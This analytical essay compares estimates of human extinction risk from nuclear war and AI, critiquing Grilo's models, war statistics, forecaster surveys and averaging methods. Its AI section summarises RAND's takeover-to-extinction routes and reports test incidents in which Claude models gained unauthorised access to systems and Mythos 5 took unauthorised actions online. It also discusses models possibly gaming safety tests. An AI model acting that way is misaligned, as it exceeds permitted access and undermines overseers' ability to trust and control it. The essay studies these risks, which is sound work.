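| 1 in 55 | 1 × 10^-5 |

The last row matches Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000 per century. For famine alone to produce a risk that high, about one global food shortage in 55 would have to kill everyone, which is hard to believe if harvests in Australia hold up. Ord's estimate also includes permanent collapse, so it doesn't require famine to be that deadly. Oman's range seems a more reasonable measure of extinction risk than Grilo's figure because it is at least a guess about extinction itself, though it is still only one scientist's guess.

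### What past wars suggest

Grilo's other figure is a prior of 6.36 × 10^-14 a year, or about 1 in 16 trillion, based on how deadly wars have been. It doesn't depend on soot or harvests.

He started with a database of combatant deaths in each year from 1816 to 2014, including deaths from disease and starvation, and doubled the figures to allow for civilians. In the worst year, war killed about 0.3% of humanity, so a war that killed everyone within a year would have to be more than 300 times as deadly. To extrapolate that far, he took the deadliest tenth of the years and fitted 111 types of statistical curve to them. Each curve gives a probability that war deaths in a year reach 100% of the population, and he took the median probability from the 100 curves that fitted best.

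Some of the curves imply that extinction is impossible, while others put its probability at more than 1% a year. The mean risk across Grilo's 100 curves is 0.13% a year, about 20 billion times the median he used. He rejects the mean because a few extreme curves determine it almost entirely. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied that they should, because when we don't know which curve is right, most of the risk comes from the possibility that one of the high-risk curves is.

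Stephen Clare, who researches conflict between great powers, put the chance of an extinction-level war at about 1% over the 77 years to 2100, or about 1 in 8,000 a year. His estimate relies on work by the political scientist Bear Braumoeller, who modelled deaths in battle with a power law. Under a power law, each doubling in the size of a war reduces its probability by the same proportion. In the studies that Clare and his co-author Rani Martin reviewed, a war at least twice as deadly is typically only about a third less likely.

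With odds like those, wars far worse than any in history are rare but not extraordinary. Braumoeller's model gives each new war a 3 in 10,000 chance of killing at least 8 billion people in battle. If wars keep breaking out about once every two years, as they have in the past, the chance of such a war by 2100 is about 1.2%. Clare's estimate is slightly lower because he thinks wars have probably become less frequent since 1945.

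A power law can't hold for wars of every size. Under a power law, a war that kills 800 million people is as likely to grow to 8 billion deaths as a war that kills 8 billion is to grow to 80 billion, which is more people than exist. The real curve must therefore drop below the power law at some point, and Grilo argues that data from the deadliest years already show this. Clare and Martin acknowledge that few researchers have compared the power law with other curves, and that those who did found several that fit about as well.

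Grilo also points out that, under a power law, an annual extinction risk close to Clare's estimate would require at least 15% of wars that kill a tenth of humanity in a year to go on to kill everyone. Clare agreed that this seemed high, and suggested his own estimate might be about ten times too high. But he thought Grilo had overcorrected, and that a probability as small as 1 in 16 trillion was a sign that something had gone wrong.

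Clare mainly objects that Grilo treats every year as a draw from the same distribution, even though weapons have changed. He argues that the Second World War was so deadly partly because of new technology, and that the distribution has probably shifted again since. Grilo answers that the area nuclear powers could destroy in a first strike has fallen by 89% since its peak in 1962. That is a good reason to think the danger has fallen since then, but most of Grilo's data comes from before anyone had nuclear weapons.

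Greenblatt suggested testing the method on deaths from asteroids over the past 200 years. Hardly anyone has died that way, so the method would give an absurdly low chance of an impact that kills a billion people. Grilo replied that the war record is much closer to extinction than the asteroid record, so it requires less extrapolation. War is therefore a better case for the method, but a gap of more than 300-fold is still very large when the data includes no nuclear exchange.

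In *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* (June 2024), Grilo tried again with records of conflicts from 1400 to 2000, which include civilian deaths. The records are patchy, so he scaled them up, assuming for example that they capture only 4% of the deaths in 1400. The median extinction risk across his fitted curves was zero. But one curve in twenty gave a risk of 5% a year or more, and at that rate humanity would have had about a 1 in 28 trillion chance of surviving those six centuries.

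Because the results varied so much, Grilo gave more weight to a simpler method. He fitted only power laws, first to all the years and then to smaller and smaller groups of the deadliest years. When he used roughly the deadliest half, the estimated risk was about 1 in 8,000 a year, the same as Clare's estimate. With only the deadliest 32 years, it fell to 9 × 10^-12. Changing the cutoff alone changed the estimate by a factor of about 14 million.

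Grilo prefers the lower result because the deadliest years should be the best guide to even deadlier ones, and he thinks 32 of them are enough. But after his adjustments, the worst years fall in the first half of the seventeenth century, during the Thirty Years' War. Many of the 32 may therefore come from a single war, which would make them much weaker evidence than years from 32 separate wars. Aaron Clauset, who studies the statistics of war, had also warned him that the extreme end of such data can appear to bend downwards by chance.

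The war record makes Clare's 1% look too high, but it can't support a figure as low as 1 in 16 trillion, because that figure depends far more on the choice of curve than on the recorded deaths. Yet Grilo's average gives this prior, based on past wars, as much weight as the calculation based on soot and famine. This cuts his final estimate to about a ninetieth of the soot and famine result.

Without the war record, and with Oman's guesses for the last step, nuclear extinction risk would be between 5.5 × 10^-9 and 5.5 × 10^-8 a year. That is roughly 900 to 9,000 times Grilo's final estimate, well beyond the 260-fold error needed to undo his ordering of the two cases.

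## How likely AI is to end humanity

Grilo puts the risk of extinction from AI at 1 in 100,000 a year, and calls the figure a guess. Nobody can test it against a long record of survival, as Snyder-Beattie and colleagues did for natural risk, and nobody has modeled the whole process. Researchers have an argument with several steps, growing evidence about the early steps, a detailed study of the last one, and many opinions about the overall risk.

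The argument runs:

1. People build AI systems that are more capable than they are.
2. Some of those systems pursue goals their makers didn't intend.
3. People can't correct or stop them.
4. Humanity dies out, or AI displaces it.

The risk is the product of the four probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Someone who gives every step 80% gets 41%, and someone who gives every step 10% gets 1 in 10,000. An eightfold disagreement about each step therefore becomes a roughly 4,000-fold disagreement about the risk of extinction.

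### Systems more capable than people

Many who accept the argument expect AI to surpass human intelligence soon. Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* quotes an expert who expects this to happen across the board in about five years unless people change course. The expert also thinks it could be more likely than not that humanity then loses all power and goes extinct. That could happen quickly, through a rogue AI, or gradually, as people hand AI more and more of the economy and government.

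People who expect advanced AI soon often assume that AI will take over AI research, so that each generation of systems helps build a better one. The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that this process would keep accelerating. He argues that good ideas get harder to find as a field matures, and that the slowest part of the work, such as running experiments or making chips, limits how fast the rest can go.

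Narayanan and Kapoor make a different objection in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, because organisations change slowly and have good reason to demand proof that a new system is reliable before using it where mistakes are dangerous. On this view, an impressive system in a laboratory has little power over the world, and people will have time to notice failures and fix them.

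Recent tests make it harder to be confident that AI can't speed up its own development. In June 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gave 38 of its hardest software tasks to Claude Mythos 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. But it sometimes misread detailed instructions, and in an open-ended research task it focused on the wrong measures of success. METR (2026) concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, though the tasks were too easy to show the limits of its abilities.

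By November, METR was less sure how much safety margin remained. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models carried a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

None of this refutes Thorstad, since research can be partly automated and still run into diminishing returns. But it does show that slow diffusion, though a good reason to expect gradual change in most of the economy, is a weaker reason to expect it inside AI companies, where the first step would happen. A hospital or an army may take decades to trust a new system, but an AI company can use one in its own research the same week.

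### Goals that nobody intended

Developers train AI by rewarding its behaviour, and many goals can lead to the same behaviour. A system whose goal is to help people and one whose goal is to get high scores may act alike until the second finds a way to score well without helping.

The obvious reply is that today's systems mostly do what people want, and even some of the researchers most worried about the future agree. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, first written for colleagues at Anthropic, evhub (2025) judged most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about later ones.

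Events in 2026 weakened that reply somewhat. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, after a set-up mistake connected them to the internet. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions online. All these tests ran without the models' usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic blamed poor operational security and two faults in the models themselves, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had already described both faults in earlier models but had not managed to remove them.

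The second step requires a system that treats people's wishes as an obstacle to its task, but the system doesn't have to hate people. The incidents, such as a model breaking into a computer to finish an exercise, are evidence that developers can produce a mild version of this by accident. They involved no aim of killing anyone and are a long way from a lasting plan against humanity.

Better test scores wouldn't necessarily show that developers had fixed the problem. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that it is hard to tell whether training has made a model safer or has taught it to do well on safety tests. She calls the science of loss-of-control risk "nascent" and thinks it is hard to say with confidence how high the risk could be, even for the next few months.

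### Stopping a system that goes wrong

People can limit what an AI can access, watch what it does and switch it off. For now, AI systems aren't capable enough to get round these defences for long. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that current systems can't cause humanity to lose control. To do so, an AI would have to be much better at carrying out long plans by itself, deceiving the people who monitor it, breaking into the systems that run the physical world and preventing anyone from switching it off.

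But developers are trying to improve some of those abilities, especially long-term planning, because they are useful. Defences that would still work against a more capable system matter most in the long run, and there is much less evidence for them.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the risk from misalignment (AI pursuing goals its makers didn't intend) is low. The company considers its models unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and thinks it very unlikely that it has missed severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in general. If such misalignment did exist, the company considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would mitigate catastrophic harm. It also acknowledges that dangerous abilities might appear suddenly as models grow, and that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. According to a blogger's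 summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company has raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low" since its previous report.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR reviewed that case in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk from the July models was probably low, and attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training. They described Anthropic's evidence as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

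Their review was fairly light and relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it, but made no redactions. The review's most important point is the reason for the low rating. If models are safe mainly because they can't do much harm, a low rating for July 2026 is weak evidence that the risk will be low in 2030.

### RAND's three routes to extinction

Losing control of AI would be a disaster, but it wouldn't necessarily lead to extinction. Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon examined whether AI could cause extinction in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (RAND, May 2025). They started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would try, and they didn't count a collapse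 that left survivors as extinction.

A RAND team examined three ways AI could wipe out humanity. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the team's conclusions and its account of what each would require.

| Route | What an AI would need | RAND's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | A role in launch decisions, a deception that leads people to launch, or unauthorised control of the weapons | No plausible way to cause extinction |
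| Pathogens | The means to acquire, design, make and spread them, and then to reach isolated survivors | Can't rule extinction out |
| Geoengineering | Large-scale chemical manufacturing, kept secret until too late | A true extinction threat, but AI's part in it is unclear |

The nuclear route fails for the reason Vermeer gave when he compared nuclear war with AI: people are too numerous and too widely spread.

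Pathogens are more dangerous because they spread by themselves. Even so, Vermeer calculates in Scientific American that a disease killing 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could be enough for the species to recover. His team thinks somebody could probably design a combination of pathogens that kills nearly everyone it infects. Reaching communities that cut themselves off as soon as they learn what is happening would be harder. An AI would have to find and kill them with robots or human helpers while the people who run its power stations and data centres were dying too. With present infrastructure, the AI would almost certainly shut down before it finished.

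The third route uses gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes would make the whole planet too hot for people. Industry could make that much, since the world already produces more plastic than that each year, but an AI would need to organise the production without inspectors or governments finding out.

All three routes would be immensely hard to complete, and the team concluded that extinction isn't plausible unless somebody is trying to cause it. The routes could also be combined. A pathogen needn't kill as many people if nuclear weapons then destroy the places where survivors gather, and a small remaining population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

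The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to raise awareness of such risks, argues in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) that the study addresses the wrong question. It objects that a superintelligent AI needn't limit itself to three methods that its human opponents have thought of. It also argues that an AI could take power long before it could kill everyone. In 1940, the Netherlands surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 of its 9 million people, about 0.01%. An AI that had won control in this way could take as long as it liked to cause extinction, and could make people do much of the work.

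A commenter replied that RAND had deliberately chosen a narrow question, and that critics who call its list too short should describe a method it missed. That demand is reasonable but doesn't address the point about control. Much of the difficulty in RAND's scenarios comes from having to act in secret and against resistance. A system that already governed people would have less need for secrecy and meet less resistance.

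But the Dutch example also supports RAND, because most of the population survived the occupation. The surrender shows how a small amount of force can win control, but it doesn't show that extinction follows. Ryan Greenblatt, who criticised Grilo's use of war statistics, guesses that if AI took over, the chance of human extinction in the next 300 years would be about 25%. Whether survivors could ever reverse a takeover is a separate question.

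RAND's requirement that the AI aim at extinction is the weakest part of the study. People have wiped out many species without intending to, by clearing forests for farms or draining marshes. An AI that covered the planet in factories without caring whether it stayed habitable could do the same to people. It would still need to control a vast amount of industry, but it wouldn't need to want anyone dead or hunt down the last survivors.

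### What experts expect

Public estimates of AI risk cover almost the whole range from 0 to 100%. The AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of doom at 99.99%, Axios reports, while Geoffrey Hinton, who helped invent modern AI, says 10–20%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10–25%. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of the field, considers any number a wild guess, and Hinton agrees that such estimates, including his own, are guesses. LeCun still thinks AI doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", which would put nuclear war above AI only if he means the same kind of outcome in both cases. Some of these people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control.

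The most careful recent survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, avoids that confusion but doesn't measure extinction either. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, it asked AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, among other things, how likely AI was to cause a global catastrophe that killed more than 10% of humanity within five years. The experts' median answers depended heavily on how fast AI improves.

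| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best people | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The forecasters broadly agreed that faster AI progress raises the risk by giving governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead to new protections before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity.

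The median expert attributes about two-thirds of all global catastrophic risk this century to AI if AI progress is rapid, but roughly 30% if it is slow, leaving most of the risk to other causes, including war and pandemics. People who expect slow progress therefore have a much better case for ranking nuclear war as the greatest threat to a large share of humanity. The survey doesn't establish whether the same is true of extinction.

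Estimates of existential risk are higher, especially among people who work on it. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in existential risk and AI safety gave a median 25% chance that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses power before 2100. The group is a poor sample of expert opinion, because most chose this work after concluding that the danger was serious. Their comments are more informative than the median. One respondent put the chance of extinction below 10% but thought a permanent loss of power much more likely. Another thought extinction would most likely come from later effects, such as a nuclear war after civilisation collapsed.

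Older surveys are mainly of historical interest because the researchers who answered them had seen much weaker systems. The largest, from 2023, included three versions of a question about human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, and the median answer to each was 5% or 10%, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported critics' complaints that speculation about the distant future was distracting people from harms AI was already doing. The 2022 forecasting tournament asked about extinction alone, but it too predates the current systems.

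Thorstad questions what a high estimate would imply. *Summary: High risk, low reward* outlines his argument, which begins with a simple model in which every century has the same value, *v*, and carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. The expected value of the future is then:

*v(1 − r) ÷ r*

Removing a fraction *f* of this century's risk adds *fv*, whatever the size of *r*, so even removing all of it adds only the value of one extra century. If the risk is high, humanity will probably die out in a later century anyway, and if it is low, there isn't much to remove. Thorstad then makes the model more favorable to reducing risk, for instance by letting each century be more valuable than the last, and still doesn't find an overwhelming case for putting existential risk before everything else.

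His argument is a good reply to people who only multiply a small risk by an enormous future. But it doesn't change the ranking of AI, nuclear war and asteroids, because in the model, lowering this century's total risk by one percentage point is worth the same whichever threat is reduced.

### Grilo's new species

Grilo bases his estimate on how species have died out in the past, rather than on multiplying the probabilities of the steps in the argument. He draws on an analysis by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who found that most extinctions came from a natural disaster, the arrival of a new species that the existing one had no chance to adapt to, or habitat damage caused by either. Grilo compares advanced AI to the new species.

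He starts with the mammal prior of 1 in a million a year and raises it tenfold, to 1 in 100,000, to allow for present conditions. He doesn't show how he chose the factor of ten. He also argues that the death tolls of past wars and terrorist attacks are strong evidence against extinction through an AI war or an AI-assisted attack, so his figure mainly represents the risk of AI outcompeting people.

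Steinhardt limits the comparison between AI and a new species to cases where the new species can reproduce without relying on the existing one. Current AI does not meet this condition at all, because people make its chips, generate its electricity and repair its machines. RAND's team reached a similar requirement by different reasoning. AI could meet the condition once robots can run a whole industrial economy, but until then the comparison makes AI look more dangerous than it is.

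The starting figure has the opposite fault, because a mammal's average lifespan includes years in which no new competitor appears. Suppose, for illustration, that a serious competitor arrives once every 100,000 years and that these arrivals cause half of all extinctions. Each arrival would then have a 5% chance of wiping the species out. If there were an even chance that an AI that was such a competitor arrived in the next 25 years, the risk of extinction would average about 1 in 1,000 a year over that period, which is 100 times Grilo's estimate and close to Ord's.

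The larger problem is that Grilo uses a different method for nuclear war. He starts both calculations with the same 1 in a million chance. For AI he applies it to every year, but for nuclear war he applies it only to years in which a nuclear war has already left the world short of food. He then averages the nuclear result with the record of past wars, which he doesn't do for AI. These choices account for the entire 1.69 million-fold gap between his two estimates.

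| Difference in method | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|
| Nuclear extinction requires a global food shortage first, at 1 in 1,809 a year | × 1,809 |
| Only the nuclear estimate includes the record of past wars | × 93.2 |
| Only the AI estimate includes an increase for present conditions | × 10 |
| All three together | × 1.69 million |

Treating AI the same way as nuclear war nearly closes the gap between the two risk estimates. If AI progress is slow, the expert panel gives a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050, or about 1 in 2,500 a year. Multiplying that by Grilo's 1 in a million chance that a catastrophe kills everyone gives an annual extinction risk of 4 × 10^-10, slightly below the 5.5 × 10^-10 he gets for nuclear war before he accounts for past wars. With rapid progress, the result is about 2 × 10^-9, or four times the nuclear figure.

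That calculation understates the risk from AI. After a nuclear winter, the soot would eventually fall out of the sky and harvests would improve each year. Survivors of an AI catastrophe might face a system that was still running, still growing and able to respond to whatever they did. Such a catastrophe is surely more likely to cause extinction than a famine that kills the same number of people, which justifies a different last step for AI.

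The real disagreement is over how different it should be. Grilo's 1 in 100,000 would be right if about 1 in 40 of the catastrophes that the panel expects under slow progress ended in extinction, or about 1 in 200 under rapid progress. Neither fraction is outlandish. Many AI catastrophes would be cyberattacks or engineered plagues that leave billions alive, but a few would be takeovers, and Greenblatt guesses that 1 in 4 of those would end in extinction. Grilo's AI estimate is therefore defensible, and possibly even low. But dividing it by his nuclear estimate is misleading, because he reached the nuclear estimate by much stricter rules.

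## How far forecasts and very small calculated probabilities can be trusted

Grilo's figure for nuclear extinction is far too small for anyone to judge by intuition. The main alternative to a calculation like his is to ask superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts. When the Forecasting Research Institute did this in 2022, the superforecasters put the yearly risk about 600,000 times higher than Grilo does, so at least one of the two figures must be badly wrong.

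### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 forecasters, 80 of them superforecasters and 89 experts on various risks. According to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, forecasters worked in teams over four stages to refine their forecasts and written reasons. The institute gave prizes for good reasons as well as good forecasts.

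Forecasters can't be rewarded for correctly predicting extinction, so for questions about dates after 2030 the organisers used reciprocal scoring. Each forecaster also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would answer, and those who came closest scored best. This rewards people for knowing what the group thinks, which makes forecasts more accurate only if the group is roughly right.

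These are the superforecasters' median answers, using the 5,000-person threshold for extinction and the one-tenth threshold for catastrophe.

| Cause | Extinction by 2100 | Catastrophe by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.38% | 2.13% |
| Nuclear war | 0.074% | 4% |
| Non-human causes, excluding pandemics | 0.0043% | 0.05% |

The AI experts' medians were much higher, at 3% for extinction and 12% for catastrophe. Nuclear experts put the chance of nuclear extinction at 0.55%, according to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*.

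Superforecasters agreed with the usual ranking for extinction but ranked nuclear war first for catastrophe. In a separate survey, they gave natural pandemics a 0.0018% chance of causing extinction by 2100, so counting natural pandemics among the natural risks would not change their ranking.

The institute also asked how participants would divide an extra $10,000 among the risks. Both groups gave the largest share to AI. But when superforecasters divided $50 billion in an imagined world that spent nothing on these risks, they gave the most to nuclear war in their answers after the tournament. They apparently thought that nuclear war deserved more money in total, but that AI was more underfunded.

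### Effort and anchoring

Several participants complained about how much work the tournament took. One spent about 90 minutes on a single first forecast and often waited more than a week for teammates' comments. About half the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Other participants remembered careless answers, such as giving an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050, or estimating that fewer than 100 people would ever be born. Hurried answers from many people could shift a median, though a few absurd ones would hardly change it.

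Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster quoted at length in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, thought the organisers spread the discussion too thinly over 59 questions. He would have preferred to concentrate on a few central disagreements, such as how suddenly AI would surpass people. He met nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, and found that many superforecasters dismissed recent AI progress as hype. Few participants changed their minds about anything.

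The experts may also have been unusually worried to begin with. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters.

A more serious problem is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to numbers one has just seen. The background material on AI risk listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were 5%. In a separate survey of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% when people answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds after seeing examples of rare events.

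That is a 750,000-fold difference. Dividing the superforecasters' nuclear figure by the same factor would put it slightly below Grilo's. An institute employee expected a smaller effect among tournament participants, who are more used to thinking about probabilities. They are very likely right, but the tournament didn't test this, and even a thousandfold effect would matter here.

### How accurate the forecasters have been

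By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the institute's report on them, found that superforecasters and experts had done about equally well, and much better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend.

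Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, to AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. The forecasters also expected clean hydrogen to become cheaper than it did, and machines to capture more carbon dioxide from the air than they did, so general caution about technology can't alone explain their AI forecasts.

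Forecasters who underestimate AI progress don't necessarily underestimate extinction risk by as much. The superforecasters who answered a survey after the tournament had given a median forecast of 0.225% for AI extinction by 2100. When the survey asked them to assume that people had built AI that could cheaply replace human labour by 2070, their estimate rose to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. So even complete confidence in rapid progress would have raised the superforecasters' estimate only about fourfold. Most of their disagreement with the experts was about what such AI would do. In May 2023, after the release of GPT-4, the institute asked a few participants again, and most kept their forecasts.

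We also can't use the track record to decide which group to believe about extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the 38 questions and views about long-term risk. Participants with the best reciprocal scores did give lower estimates, with the top fifth of superforecasters putting the probability of AI extinction by 2100 at 0.088%. But superforecasters scored well mainly by predicting one another, and they belong to a small community that often discusses forecasts, so their agreement may reflect those conversations as much as the evidence.

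### Grilo's reasons for not deferring

The superforecasters gave nuclear extinction a 0.01% chance by 2050. Spread evenly over 28 years, that is 3.57 × 10^-6 a year, compared with Grilo's estimate of 5.93 × 10^-12. Grilo kept his own figure mainly because he had read the participants' arguments and found little in them to support their higher one. Many participants described extinction as close to impossible even in the worst wars. One wrote that "almost certainly some people would survive on islands or in caves". Ten of 161 forecasters put the risk by 2100 at exactly zero.

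He also thinks people tend to give probabilities between 1% and 99% for events they don't understand well. That range covers nearly all of an ordinary scale from 0% to 100%, but almost none of the possible orders of magnitude. He adds that his own estimate uses more explicit modelling, and that there is hardly any evidence about how well anyone forecasts very rare events.

The first two reasons are good, and the survey of the public supports the second. If a forecaster's written argument is that somebody would survive almost any war, a median of 0.074% looks more like a way of saying "very unlikely" than a measurement. But the lack of evidence about rare events counts equally against Grilo. Explicit modelling makes his mistakes easier to find, though it doesn't show that he made none.

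### When the calculation itself is wrong

A calculated probability is right only if the calculation is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, allow for this with a formula:

*P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)*

Here X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound. The original calculation can provide only P(X | A), the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound.

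Suppose an analyst calculates that the risk of catastrophe is 1 in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it does. The total risk is then just over 1 in a million, about a thousand times the calculated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw.

Flaws in scientific work are common enough to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. About 11% of statistical results in a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors. Experts can also leave something out of a model even when the stakes are high. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4–8 megatons and got 15, because they had neglected the contribution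 of one form of lithium.

Grilo's nuclear post once contained an error of this kind. He estimated the chance that no species as capable as humans would ever evolve again if an asteroid killed everyone. A commenter noticed that he had assumed no other large asteroid would arrive over the next billion years. Correcting this made the probability about 1,950 times as high. The correction didn't affect his ranking, but it shows how much one overlooked assumption can change a very small probability.

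His nuclear estimate is so low that giving even a little weight to a less extreme one would raise it substantially. If there were a 1% chance that he was wrong to use the record of past wars, and his own calculation from soot and famine were right in that case, his final figure would almost double. If the alternative were instead a risk of 1 in a million a year, the same 1% chance would make the figure about 1,700 times as high.

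A commenter on the post asked whether Grilo could make 170 billion predictions on separate topics and expect to be wrong only once. Grilo thought this objection was too general. He replied that the human body is complicated too, but the chance of somebody naturally growing ten metres tall is still astronomically low.

The commenter answered that billions of people have provided evidence about height, whereas nobody has seen a nuclear war between two nuclear powers, and thought a financial comparison was better. A standard model of mortgage-backed securities in 2007 might have put the chance of the coming defaults at around 10^-200. A banker who cautiously raised that to 10^-198 would still have been far too low. If a program meant to print random digits starts with 200 zeros, the calculated chance of that output is also 10^-200, but a bug is a much more likely explanation.

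Grilo agreed that a risk estimate should average over one's uncertainty, and that 10^-20 would be overconfident. But he thought he had already allowed for that uncertainty by fitting many curves to past wars and by putting the chance that a global food shortage kills everyone at 1 in a million.

Neither allowance covers enough. All the curves are based on the same wars, so they could all be wrong. The 1 in a million figure applies only once a war has left the world short of food. If a war led to extinction in some other way, such as by releasing biological weapons, the soot and famine calculation would not include it.

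### Whether any tiny probability survives

Although any calculation might be wrong, Grilo warns against concluding that every model with a very low result must be wrong by many orders of magnitude, which would seem to rule out tiny probabilities altogether. He points out that somebody who knew nothing about lotteries might guess that a ticket had a 0.1% chance of winning when the true figure was 1 in 100 million.

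Ord and colleagues agree that people can know some very small probabilities, and they use lotteries as an example too. But lottery organisers design the process that picks the winner and can test it, whereas nobody has that kind of knowledge about how a nuclear war would end.

A curve fitted to measured heights is much weaker evidence that a height is impossible than known physical limits are. In another exchange with Grilo, a researcher agreed that no child born in 2024 would grow tall enough to reach the Sun, because the limits of muscle, food, oxygen and lifespan each rule it out. If men average 172 centimetres with a standard deviation of 8, a bell curve gives a man about a 1 in a billion billion chance of reaching 242 centimetres. Yet Grilo noted that the 33rd tallest person on record was that tall. Some of the tallest people had medical conditions, which a curve fitted to everyone else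 would miss.

Grilo replied that he wouldn't have made that mistake about height, because he extrapolates from the most extreme cases rather than from the middle of the data. He is right about height, but extreme cases help only if they include the process that matters, and his data on past wars include no nuclear exchange.

Independent arguments can make a tiny probability credible. Physicists gave several reasons why the Large Hadron Collider couldn't create a dangerous black hole. One was that any black hole it created should evaporate at once. Another was that, if black holes could last and grow quickly, cosmic rays would already have created some that destroyed dense stars astronomers can still see. If three independent arguments each have a 1 in 100 chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is 1 in a million. Grilo uses two methods to estimate the risk from nuclear war, but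 their results differ by a factor of about 8,700, so neither result can confirm that the other is precise.

He also suggests that unknown factors could make the risk lower as easily as higher. With an estimate this small, the two possibilities don't cancel out. If the true risk is equally likely to be a thousand times lower or a thousand times higher than the estimate, the average of the two is about 500 times the estimate.

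It still matters which alternatives deserve any weight. In Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), David Thorstad argues against giving an implausible claim a 1% chance just because a lot would follow if it were true. He writes that anyone can invent more claims like this, for example that a dictator named Carol will torture everybody for a very long time. These claims can't all be true, so most of them must have tiny probabilities. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell replied that reasonable people disagree about which claims are implausible, so Thorstad can't treat his own starting point as the default.

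Thorstad's demand for evidence is fair, but a higher estimate of nuclear risk has more evidence behind it than Carol can offer. Oman's guess about the aftermath of a severe nuclear winter implies a risk hundreds or thousands of times Grilo's, and the food models leave out several known dangers. The superforecasters' much higher figure has less support, because so many of their written arguments were for near-certain survival.

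### How the averaging decides the result

Even someone who accepts both of Grilo's nuclear estimates has to decide how to combine them. He uses the geometric mean, the square root of their product:

*√(6.36 × 10^-14 × 5.53 × 10^-10) = 5.93 × 10^-12*

The arithmetic mean, half their sum, is 2.77 × 10^-10, or about 47 times as high. The difference comes entirely from the choice of mean, not from any fact about nuclear war.

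Some evidence supports the geometric approach. In a test on 856 resolved Metaculus questions, a version that averages odds rather than probabilities was slightly more accurate than the ordinary average of people's forecasts. But those forecasters had mostly considered the same evidence, and the questions weren't about one-in-a-trillion events.

The ordinary average is better than the geometric mean when two estimates rest on incompatible assumptions and we don't know which is right. Suppose one surveyor says a house has a 50% chance of collapsing tonight and another says 1 in 10 trillion. If each is equally likely to be right, the chance of collapse is about 25%, which is too high for anyone to sleep there. The geometric mean is about 1 in 4.5 million, which would make the house seem safe.

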